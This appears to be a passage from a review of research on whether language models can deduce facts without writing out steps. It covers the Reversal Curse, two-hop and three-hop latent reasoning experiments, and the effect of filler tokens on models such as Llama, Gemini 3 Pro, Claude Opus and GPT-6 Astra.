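GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It was right 71.1% of the time when comparing the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, although it could state 99% of the dates correctly. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had less training data about the earlier group. Dates within a single decade are also closer together, which makes them harder to compare. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on such examples in May 2024, and Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that larger models would easily overcome the problem. Greenblatt later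 found that recent models can answer some two-hop and three-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, which suggests that this view was too pessimistic, at least for natural facts.

### Equality, order and inclusion

Names and professions carry associations from pretraining. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* avoids these associations by using symbols the model has never seen. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail.

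The researchers add new tokens to the model's vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and the new embeddings start out random. The researchers then train the model on questions such as "Is v1 smaller than v2?" with the correct answers, adjusting only the new embeddings until the model gets these questions right. The embeddings for v1 and v2 must therefore produce the right answers through the way the network already handles "smaller than".

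In the simplest version, Llama-3-8B learned only neighboring links, such as v1 < v2 and v2 < v3. It then accepted 97–99% of the statements that follow by transitivity, such as v1 < v3. This is weak evidence that it applied the rule, because it rejected only 1% of reversed statements such as v2 < v1. Every training statement about order had been true, and the model had apparently learned to label all such statements true.

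A second version added examples of other properties, including false statements. When testing transitivity, for instance, the researchers also trained the model on the fact that larger items are not smaller than smaller ones. This gave more informative results for Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Smaller than (<) | Equal to (=) | Proper subset of (⊂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing an item with itself | 58% | 98% | 45% |
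| Swapping the two items | 12% for neighbors, 97% for the most distant pairs | 62–72% | 65% for neighbors, 94% for the most distant pairs |
| Chaining links | 61% for two links, 90% for nine | 57% for two links, 45% for four | 63–68% |

Swapping the items keeps an equality true but makes the other two relations false, so the correct answer differs between columns. Across all tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 65% and Mistral-7B 60%, against a baseline of 49%. The models usually did better than chance, but their answers to individual questions were unreliable.

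For order, accuracy rose with the number of links, the opposite of what we would expect if the model worked through the chain one link at a time. Shaki and colleagues suggest instead that training places the symbols roughly along a line, much as the model already represents numbers, and that the model compares their positions. Small errors in placement then matter less for symbols that are far apart. People show a similar effect when they compare numbers. Plots of the embeddings support this account, although the pattern appears only after averaging ten training runs. The published version concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training rather than when the model is asked the question. That can't fully explain the results for equality, where longer chains were harder.

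Shaki and colleagues also argue that their models' success at symmetry explains the Reversal Curse. They attribute the curse to the ambiguity of "is", which can mean "equals" or something weaker. For example, "students are humans" doesn't imply that humans are students. This is a fair warning about the phrase "A is B", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise stresses that swapping the two terms is not always a valid inference. But it also points out that the curse isn't limited to the word "is", and the results on parents, birth dates and instructions support this.

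Apart from wording, the symmetry test is also easier because it supplies both symbols and asks only for a yes or no, whereas the Reversal Curse experiments require the model to produce a name it was never trained to predict. Training on "Is v1 equal to v2? Yes" also adjusts the embeddings of both symbols, because both come before the answer. Even so, Mistral-7B scored only 40–49% on symmetry in the second version.

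### Attempts to remove the reversal failure

Newer models still have trouble with reversed questions when they learn facts in the usual way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) repeated the celebrity test with Google's Gemma-3 4B, whose accuracy on these questions was close to zero.

Changing what the model has to predict helps a lot. Training Gemma to write out full sentences from copies with some words hidden raised its accuracy on reversed questions to 45.0%. BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words, reached 86.4%. In both cases the gain disappeared if training never hid the first name in the sentence. The method works by making the model predict the first name from the words after it, which ordinary training doesn't do. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked like separate entries,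 with no sign of a simple operation that turns one into the other.

Other changes to training have had similar success. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a different finetuning objective improved Llama's results by about 70 percentage points. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found no reversal failure in a diffusion model, a kind of language model that doesn't have to write from left to right. Developers can also add reversed sentences to the training data, but then the model doesn't need to deduce the conclusion because it was trained on it.

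Ma and colleagues' method comes closer to deduction, because it leaves the training objective and the direction in which the facts are stated unchanged. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented married couples. Along with facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", the training data included statements that add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". When asked to name the wife of a husband such as Bob, the model was right nearly half the time, compared with 0% of the time after training on the husbands alone.

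This result is fragile. The more obvious filler "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were numbers one token long, but fell to 10% for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn from the filler to repeat whatever name followed "wife of", so it would answer that Bob's wife was Bob.

None of these experiments tested the largest current models. Their training data probably contains most well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the failure in everyday use. The failure would still show up for facts that appear in only one order, as many obscure ones do.

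### A missing rule or a missing route?

When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it with 97–100% accuracy. This suggests that the models know the rule but can't retrieve the stored fact. Similarly, a printed phone book contains everyone's number but is little use for finding the name that goes with a number.

The prompt test alone is weak support for this. Each prompt contained the relevant statement and three worked examples, so a model could succeed by copying the other half of that statement. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence from small models they trained from scratch on invented families. If the training text said that A is the father of B, they asked who the son of A is. This question requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, as in training. Accuracy exceeded 95% in some conditions and dropped substantially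 when the question reversed the order of the names.

These models could have reached high accuracy by linking A with B and ignoring the relation. In some of the high-accuracy conditions, they scored near zero when the prompt described new people and asked for the same inference. But when trained on more families, they completed such sentences about new people correctly more than 95% of the time, which requires something like the rule.

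GPT-4's handling of books also suggests that the problem is one of access. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, Allen-Zhu and Li observed it finding the preceding verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after a verse's text, so GPT-4 had learned to recall the number from the text and the text from the number.

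The reply is largely right about reversal, but it doesn't cover the other failures. A model that recalls Anya's birth month and knows which months are even has both the fact and the rule, yet it may still need thousands of examples before it can combine them without writing out the steps. Models also don't always know the rule well enough to apply it to premises in the prompt. Llama-3-8B scored only 37–39% on transitivity when it was given the ordering facts and had to answer immediately.

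The reversal failure can also prevent longer chains of deduction. A model that has read "Hay is married to Russ", but never the same fact with Russ first, may be unable to recall Hay when given Russ. It would then fail to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, even if it could combine two facts well.

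## Can a model combine two facts it learned in separate documents?

Models almost never combine two invented facts from separate documents unless they can write out the intermediate step. They sometimes succeed without writing it out when one of the facts is real and they learned it in pretraining. In these experiments, at least one fact in each pair is invented, so the pretraining data can't contain the combined answer.

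### From a company to its chatbot

In Experiment 1c, an early test of this kind, Berglund and colleagues made the chatbot experiments harder by not naming the chatbot in the prompt. They referred to Pangolin as "Latent's AI assistant", after the fictitious company that makes it, or as the assistant with a 64k context window. Some training documents stated that Latent makes Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but no document connected Latent with German. The model had to combine the two facts to infer that Latent's assistant answers in German.

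The training set kept the paraphrased descriptions and the auxiliary demonstrations from the earlier experiment. It also included 200 documents per chatbot linking the chatbot's name to its aliases. In further demonstrations, the auxiliary chatbots used an alias to work out their own names in writing before replying.

The best model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-1, averaged only 9% across the seven chatbots. Berglund and colleagues still believe that models were reasoning in this experiment, because with one prompt format, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions for Pangolin. The questions were in English and mentioned neither German nor Pangolin, so the researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the replies.

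This argument relies on one of seven chains. Scores on the other six tasks were mostly close to zero, including Quokka's, which should have been the easiest. GPT-3-175B had produced Quokka's fixed sentence whenever the prompt named Quokka. It would be odd for a model to work out who Pangolin is from its aliases but not who Quokka is. Finetuning may instead have made German replies more likely for any chatbot in that prompt format, which put the question and the reply in quotation marks, somewhat like a phrasebook. Counting the German replies to prompts about the other chatbots would help separate the two explanations.

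### Inferring birth years

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* tests models on invented people, such as XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter, born between 1991 and 2010. Each training fact is either an attribute (one person's birth year) or a relation (whether two people were born in the same year). The researchers finetuned Llama 2 13B Chat until it answered more than 90% of questions about these facts correctly, then asked it to draw conclusions that follow from two of them.

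The model was tested on three kinds of conclusion. In the first, it had learned two people's birth years and was asked whether they were the same. In the second, it had learned one person's birth year and that a second person shares it, and was asked for the second person's birth year. In the third, it had learned that two people each share a birth year with a third person, and was asked whether those two share a birth year with each other.

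| Condition | Two birth years: same year? | One birth year and a shared-year link: which year? | Two shared-year links: same year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Facts trained separately | 50.8% | 5.0% | 50.5% |
| Facts trained side by side | 51.8% | 6.0% | 52.5% |
| Examples of the inference added to training | 56.0% | 7.5% | 59.5% |
| Model trained to write out the facts first | 93.5% | 7.5% | 52.0% |
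| Facts in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |

After training on the facts alone, the model did no better than guessing, even when the facts were next to each other in the same document. Adding worked examples of the inference helped only slightly, even with ten thousand training instances. Results were similar for harder questions, such as which of two people is older, and for four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The best score among those four models on any yes-or-no task was 59.7%, from Pythia-12B on comparing ages.

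The first column is the best evidence of a failure to combine facts. When the model wrote out the two birth years before answering, it recalled them correctly 89.8% of the time and reached the right conclusion 93.5% of the time. A yes-or-no answer can be right even if one of the years is wrong. The model could therefore recall and compare the years when it wrote them out, but not when it had to answer immediately. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the same difficulty with the luckiness of college majors.

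The other two columns provide much less evidence about combining facts. When the model tried to write out a relation, it never named the right person, so it was missing one of the premises. The researchers connect this with the Reversal Curse, but they had put the two names in random order for relations such as sharing a birth year. A better explanation may be that the training questions were about whether two named people were born in the same year, which gives a model practice at judging a pair of names but little at producing one name from the other.

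The study also treats translation as a relation. For example, a model learns in English that XenoGlimmer was born in 2010, learns separately that the German form of the name is XenoSchimmer, and then has to answer a question in German about XenoSchimmer's birth year. Across nine languages, accuracy averaged 9.6% when the two facts were separate and 11.4% when the translation appeared in parentheses after the English name, compared with 5% for guessing.

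The researchers suggest that models may learn translation differently from other relations. But the model may also have recognized part of the name, since XenoGlimmer and XenoSchimmer are spelled similarly. With separate facts, the four languages that use the Latin alphabet averaged 13%, and the five that use other scripts averaged 7%. German scored highest, at 18%, while Arabic scored 4%. This pattern fits the spelling explanation, although French and Italian scored only 8.5% each.

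### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues designed a larger and more carefully controlled test, and the example of Russ, Hay and Showing comes from it. They invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birth city. The names are odd because they wanted each to be a single token for Llama 3.

They used 450 of the triplets to demonstrate the task and held out the other 243 for testing:

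| | Both one-hop questions | Two-hop question with steps written out | Two-hop question answered immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated triplets | training | training | training |
| 243 held-out triplets | training | test | test |

Each training question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question-answer pairs. The demonstrated triplets gave the model hundreds of examples of answering a two-hop question immediately. If the model learned a general method from these examples, it could apply that method to the held-out triplets, whose single facts it had also learned. The combined answers for the held-out triplets appeared nowhere in its training data, so it couldn't have memorized them.

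The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four answered the one-hop questions almost perfectly. They did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy could miss a weak ability, so the researchers also measured the test loss of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. The loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct city. They compared it with the loss after shuffling the answers, so that each question was paired with a city from another question. If the models had even a slight tendency to favor the right city, the loss would have been lower for the real answers, but the two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

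Two details of the test made it less likely that a model would fail despite being able to combine the facts. Every prompt included 20 worked examples, so the models could see what kind of answer to give. The researchers also restricted the answers of Llama and Qwen to names of cities that were answers in the test, so they couldn't lose points by replying in the wrong format.

The one-hop test reused questions from training, so the models might have scored near-perfectly by reciting familiar wording. The answers written out in steps are better evidence that the models knew the facts, because a model must recall both facts to answer a new question about Russ's spouse this way.

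When the researchers removed the examples with written steps, or all the two-hop examples, from the training data, Llama became much worse at answering in steps and stayed at chance when answering immediately. They also tried to control which layers stored each fact and to train the network to represent the bridge entity internally, but neither helped.

The result might still depend on how little the models had learned about each person. Hay appears in only two facts, as someone's spouse and as someone born in Showing, while real people and places usually appear in many more. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that their mixture of single and combined facts may have given the models too little reason to learn to combine facts.

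### When the facts appear together

In the next experiment, Balesni and colleagues put the two facts about each held-out triplet in the same training document. They always stated the marriage before the birthplace to avoid the Reversal Curse. Llama 3 8B could now answer some of the two-hop questions immediately.

This is weaker evidence of deduction than it first appears, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to associate them directly, without using the fact that Hay is Russ's spouse. The researchers suggest that this may be why putting both facts in one document works. With separate documents, the model learns to predict only Hay from Russ, not Showing.

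The experiments also included documents with other information between the two facts. Details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples reduced accuracy but left it above chance, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even then, the test loss was lower than for random answers.

A direct association could also explain these results. A document about four couples contains four cities. If a model associated Russ with all four and picked one at random, it would be right 25% of the time, far more often than if it guessed from all the cities in the test. Accuracy above chance therefore doesn't show that the model used Hay to find the right city.

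The birth-year study found almost no benefit from placing facts side by side, and this difference may have a similar cause. Two of its three tasks require a yes or no answer, so a model can't solve them just by associating names that appear together. Its side-by-side training also lacked examples of the combined question, whereas Balesni and colleagues gave their models hundreds. Neither point fully explains the 6% accuracy on the third task, where the answer was a year that appeared in the document.

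Balesni and colleagues also asked Llama the two-hop question without finetuning it, putting the facts in the prompt instead. Each prompt described the target couple and ten others in random order. Llama answered some of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. This isn't out-of-context reasoning, but it helps to locate the problem, because the model can refer back to both facts in the prompt and doesn't have to retrieve either from its parameters.

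Immediate answers aren't always reliable, even when the facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. In a prompt with 11 couples, choosing a city at random would be right 9% of the time. The birth-year study put only the necessary facts in its prompts, which may partly explain its high scores.

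### One invented fact and one real fact

In Balesni and colleagues' last experiment, each chain combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they finetuned Llama 3 8B on the statement that Scala is the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked Llama who created Nadia's favorite programming language, and it had to answer immediately.

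They built 17 datasets of this kind, each with around 20 invented facts that linked fictional people to real things. They finetuned Llama separately on each dataset, three times, and asked 63 types of two-hop question in total. These were the average results:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First fact alone (invented) | above 99% |
| Second fact alone (real) | about 65% |
| Both facts, answered immediately | about 20% |

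Llama couldn't have memorized the link between Nadia and Odersky, and it had no examples of two-hop questions about these people to learn from. It could still guess, since a question about programming languages has a limited number of plausible answers. But its test loss was well below the loss for shuffled answers, which means it gave more probability to the right answer for each person. This is strong evidence that it combined the two facts at least some of the time. Its performance varied substantially with the type of question.

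This success surprised Balesni and colleagues. If models store finetuned facts differently from pretrained ones, that might explain the failure on Russ and Hay, but it isn't obvious why a model could then combine one fact of each kind. In preliminary tests, differences in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases didn't account for the contrast.

The researchers' tentative explanation is that the bridge entity has two roles. A model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns who Russ's spouse is, but it learns to respond to "Hay" in a question when it learns where Hay was born. The internal representation that is good for producing the name may not be suitable for looking up the next fact. The researchers don't explain why this would be less of a problem for Scala, but Llama's training before finetuning had included Scala in many different contexts.

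Research on models trained from scratch suggests a possible explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that small transformers could use a fact as the second step only if they had seen it in that role during training. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also presents evidence that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps. Pretraining may have given Llama both copies of its facts about Scala, whereas finetuning gave it only one copy of its facts about Hay.

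*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) later repeated the half-invented test on 18 datasets with 1,380 two-hop questions and got a similar result. After ordinary finetuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 11%. When the questions named the real entity directly, so the models needed only the second fact, they scored 67% and 66%.

Shi then added a term to the training loss that pushed the model to represent a description of the bridge entity, such as "Nadia's favorite programming language", the same way it represents the entity's name. This raised two-hop accuracy to 49% for Llama and 41% for Qwen, without any two-hop questions in the training data. These models could evidently perform the second lookup much more often than after ordinary finetuning. However, the method relies on the model already having a useful representation of the bridge entity, so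 this result doesn't show that it would work for Hay.

Shi also taught models new facts about real people, for example that someone is now a citizen of Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary finetuning, each of three models answered 30% of such questions correctly. With the original facts, they answered 51–54% of questions about the same chains correctly, though memorized answers may have helped. When the finetuned models were wrong, they had often made the first lookup but not the second, and gave the bridge entity as their answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

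### How often did Llama combine facts it knew?

Llama's 20% in the half-invented test understates its ability to combine facts, because it didn't know about a third of the real ones. The composition-rate formula can adjust for this, with 99% for the first fact and 65% for the second:

0.20 ≈ 0.99 × 0.65 × composition rate

composition rate ≈ 0.20 / 0.64 ≈ 31%

So when Llama had learned both facts, it gave the right answer immediately a little less than a third of the time. The formula assumes that learning one fact is independent of learning the other. This assumption can cause large errors, but not here, because Llama had learned nearly all the first facts. The share of chains for which it had learned both must therefore be between 64% and 65%.

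Averaging is a bigger problem. The 65% and the 20% are averages over very different types of question, and dividing one average by another doesn't give the average composition rate. Suppose there were only two datasets, of equal size, and the model knew every invented fact:

| | Second fact known | Two-hop accuracy | Composition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 90% | 36% | 40% |
| Dataset B | 40% | 4% | 10% |
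| Average | 65% | 20% | 25% |

Dividing the average accuracies gives 20 / 65, or 31%, while averaging the two composition rates gives 25%. The first figure is the share of all known chains that the model completes, so it gives more weight to dataset A, where the model knows more facts. The second weights the datasets equally. Both are valid, but a single figure of 31% could describe a model that combines facts moderately well on every topic or one that combines them on only a few.

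Lucky guesses also inflate the estimate. Suppose that Llama guessed correctly 5% of the time whenever it failed to combine the facts. If r is the composition rate and Llama knew both facts for 64% of the chains, then

0.20 = 0.64r + 0.05 × (1 − 0.64r),

which gives a rate of about 25%. The 5% is only an illustration, but any lucky guesses at all would put the true rate below 31%.

### Why the "curse" became "lessons"

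Balesni, Korbak and Evans first published their study in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that language models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn" A→C. The final version has a more neutral title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and its abstract calls language models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

The most important reason for the change is the half-invented experiment, in which a model trained on A→B sometimes reached C. The experiment's design builds on work that Feng and colleagues released in December 2024, so the experiment was probably not in the first version. The final version still reports the failure on wholly invented facts, but the researchers no longer treat it as a general limit.

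The original title also suggested a comparison with the Reversal Curse, which all three researchers had helped to document. The comparison is limited because models fail to reverse facts from both pretraining and finetuning if they have seen them in only one order, while their ability to combine facts depends much more on where the facts came from. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions about natural facts without writing out intermediate steps, although memorization is harder to rule out with such facts.

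The failure on synthetic facts is avoidable. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that transformers in a synthetic setting could combine separately learned facts once their training data included a small extra task that maps each bridge entity to itself.

Other researchers still use the name "two-hop curse", but not always for the same thing. Shi applies it to the half-invented questions, on which Llama scored 17%, while Balesni and colleagues present Llama's similar score of about 20% in their own study as a success. The judgments differ because Balesni and colleagues asked whether a model can ever combine the facts internally, while Shi wanted a model that could use a newly learned fact reliably.

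## Can a model combine facts it learned in pretraining?

Recent models can often answer two-hop questions about the real world without writing out any steps, and the best can answer questions with three or more hops. Older models mostly failed, except on a few kinds of question. Memorized answers and shortcuts are harder to rule out with these questions than with Russ and Hay, but artificial finetuning can't explain a failure.

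### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 thousands of two-hop questions about celebrities. Each question combined two familiar kinds of fact, such as a person's country of birth and that country's calling code, in a way that hardly anyone would have written down. Even when GPT-3 correctly answered a separate question about each fact, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, a failure rate called the compositionality gap.

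Accuracy varied widely around the average. GPT-3 correctly gave the internet domain of a celebrity's country of birth about 85% of the time. It correctly named the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in a celebrity's year of birth about 1% of the time, even though it answered about 80% of the one-hop questions correctly.

Shortcuts may explain part of the 85%. For example, British celebrities appear on many pages with .uk addresses, so a model could link a celebrity's name to the domain without using the country. Balesni and colleagues describe the evidence before their study as mixed and inconclusive.

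### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues addressed this problem in a later study with a dataset called SOCRATES. Their main rule was to exclude any question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. This rule excludes the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, because many pages mention both Johansson and the United States. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched large public collections of text instead. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing a common answer or by matching part of a name, as when a university's name contains the name of its city.

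On the remaining questions, the composition rate depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models that could write out their steps did much better overall.

Press and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between countries and years. The contrast remained after the filtering, so shortcuts can't be the only reason that countries are easier. A likely reason is that a person's country is relevant to much of what people write about them, so a model may recall it whenever the name appears. Birth years come up less often, and 1984 is easy to confuse with 1983 or 1985. A country is also the subject of many sentences about its capital, language or currency, which train a model to recall other facts when given the country.

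The filtering is imperfect because two entities that never appear on the same page in a public collection may still do so in a company's private training data. But a few missed pages are unlikely to explain a rate as high as 80%.

### Questions that run through numbers

Greenblatt's test of newer models concentrates on the harder kind of bridge. Nearly every question starts with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which someone died or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress. A second template uses that number to pick out something else:

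- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that many places down the list in joining the union
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America contest in the year 1900 plus that number

"What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires a model to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. If the answer is a state or a prizewinner, a third template can extend the chain to the state's flower or motto, or to the day of the month the prizewinner was born. Some of these answers are numbers, which allows a fourth hop. No question uses the same type of template twice, so a chain can't loop back on itself.

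Probably nobody has published a list matching elements to the ages at which inventors died, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Guessing would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts with meaningless text added after the question, which helps these models. GPT-4, from 2023, did slightly better than guessing on two-hop questions and no better than guessing on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near the level of guessing.

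Missing facts explain very little of Claude Opus 4.5's failure. It answered 99.7% of the one-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt reports this check only for Opus 4.5. An older model like GPT-4 may not know how many seats North Dakota's lower house has, so its composition rate could be somewhat higher than its raw score.

A simple calculation helps in interpreting the fall from two hops to three. Suppose a model succeeds at each join between two facts with the same probability c, and knows all the facts. A two-hop question has one join, a three-hop question has two and a four-hop question has three, so the expected accuracies are

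two hops: c, three hops: c², four hops: c³.

For Gemini 3 Pro, c is 0.60, which predicts 36% on three hops, and the model scored 34%. For Opus 4, the prediction is 10% and the score was 7%. So a third hop is about as hard as the second, or slightly harder. On four hops, the same rule predicts 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its score was close to chance.

This sudden drop suggests that the model cannot perform enough sequential steps, as one would expect of a network with a fixed number of layers. The questions may also contribute, because many of the four-hop chains include an obscure intermediate fact, the day of the month on which a prizewinner was born.

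### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The meaningless text in these prompts consists of filler tokens, which have no bearing on the question. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Because the experimenter writes the filler, the model can't use it to note down intermediate results, so its answers still count as latent reasoning.

| | Without filler | With filler |
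|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times in the prompt works about as well as adding filler. Where Greenblatt could measure the effect reliably, accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly with the amount of filler or the number of repeats.

Filler can help because a transformer processes even meaningless tokens, and each one gives the model another position at which to compute something about the question. The answer can draw on all of these positions. In an ordinary transformer, though, filler doesn't lengthen the longest possible sequence of steps. Each layer can use only what earlier layers produced, at its own position or previous ones, so 300 extra tokens add parallel computation but no layers. The model may be making several attempts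 at the same lookup, or starting the lookup with a better representation of the question. Repeating the question plausibly helps for a similar reason, since the model processes the second copy with the whole first copy already in context.

Greenblatt notes in an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens in previous studies. In the post's tests, Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, and filler tokens raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

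The effect also appears in large open models. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions such as the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Some correct answers must be lucky guesses, because there are only 26 letters and a few of them end a large share of names. But filler wouldn't make lucky guesses more common, so the improvement is probably real. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, improved by 4 percentage points on these questions but didn't improve on sums.

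Brauer and colleagues also varied the filler. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on a simple task of adding a number to a recalled fact. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all. That fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read. The researchers also found traces of the intermediate results at those positions.

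Models can also write their own filler. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples containing filler. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when the filler was 25 dots and to 45.8% when it was counting. The equations were in the prompt, so this test didn't require recalled facts.

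Both sets of figures are useful for assessing out-of-context deduction. Gemini's 46% measures what it can do when it must answer immediately after the question. Greenblatt considers the 60% more representative of what a model could do in practice, because it will usually have some text in which to carry out hidden computation.

### Why adding facts is easier than chaining them

The question "What is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died?" also requires recalling two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the model can look both up at the same time, in the same layers, and then add them. When the facts form a chain, the second lookup can't begin until the first has produced a result.

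The AI researcher Leo Gao proposed this question in January 2023 as a test of whether models would still struggle to combine facts by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder version asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Opus 4.5 got this wrong every time, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

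Greenblatt then wrote many questions of both types. Opus 4.5 saw each question five times, and Gemini had filler:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The second task adds a single lookup, which Opus 4.5 can do almost perfectly in isolation. Adding it still reduced the model's accuracy by more than 90%. The second set of questions also leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but sums that included an atomic number were about as hard as the others, so this difference can't account for much of the fall.

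A model that computes the sum in its last few layers can output it, but has no layers left for looking up the element. This would explain why Opus 4.5 is good at the first task and so poor at the second.

Longer sums are still difficult. Greenblatt expected models to get perhaps half of the five-number sums right, but they did worse, although they were better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of facts. Their wrong answers were often close. When Gemini had to add six recalled numbers, it came within 10 of the correct total about three quarters of the time, on totals that were typically in the hundreds. A near miss is much less useful in the middle of a chain, because a model that arrives at element 81 instead of element 82 continues with the wrong element.

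Chaining is also much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with every possible answer to each hop, so it only had to find the matching entries. With repeats, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a four-hop chain in its forward passes, but it has trouble when it must also recall each fact from its parameters.

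### Weak points of the test

Greenblatt's questions use only a few templates, and the scores depend on which facts go into them. On a set of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini's unusually good recall of prizewinners, who don't appear in the easier set. The two models score almost the same on that set, so the gap between 60% and 31% partly reflects which facts each model recalls well. Newer models also don't always do better, as Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5, on the main test.

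The Gemini figures may also be inaccurate because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the beginning of Gemini's reply for it and including 20 worked examples in the prompt, which made it much less likely to reason before answering. Gemini's scores could still be too low because of the unusual format, or too high if some reasoning went undetected.

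There is good evidence against large-scale hidden reasoning. Greenblatt limited replies to 20 tokens, too few for much useful reasoning, and removing the limit made little difference. Gemini also scored near chance on four-hop questions, which should have been easy if it were writing out hidden steps. Greenblatt puts the probability of a significant overestimate at a bit less than 10%.

### GPT-6 Astra

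OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can follow longer chains than the models Greenblatt tested. The most direct evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, in which Subramani wrote 24 questions by hand and gave them to Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed both models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning in any of the 540 replies from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

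Four of the questions share the same ending. They ask which airport serves a certain city, which inventor the airport is named after, how many letters are in the inventor's surname and which element has that atomic number. They differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
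| The same, but describing the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
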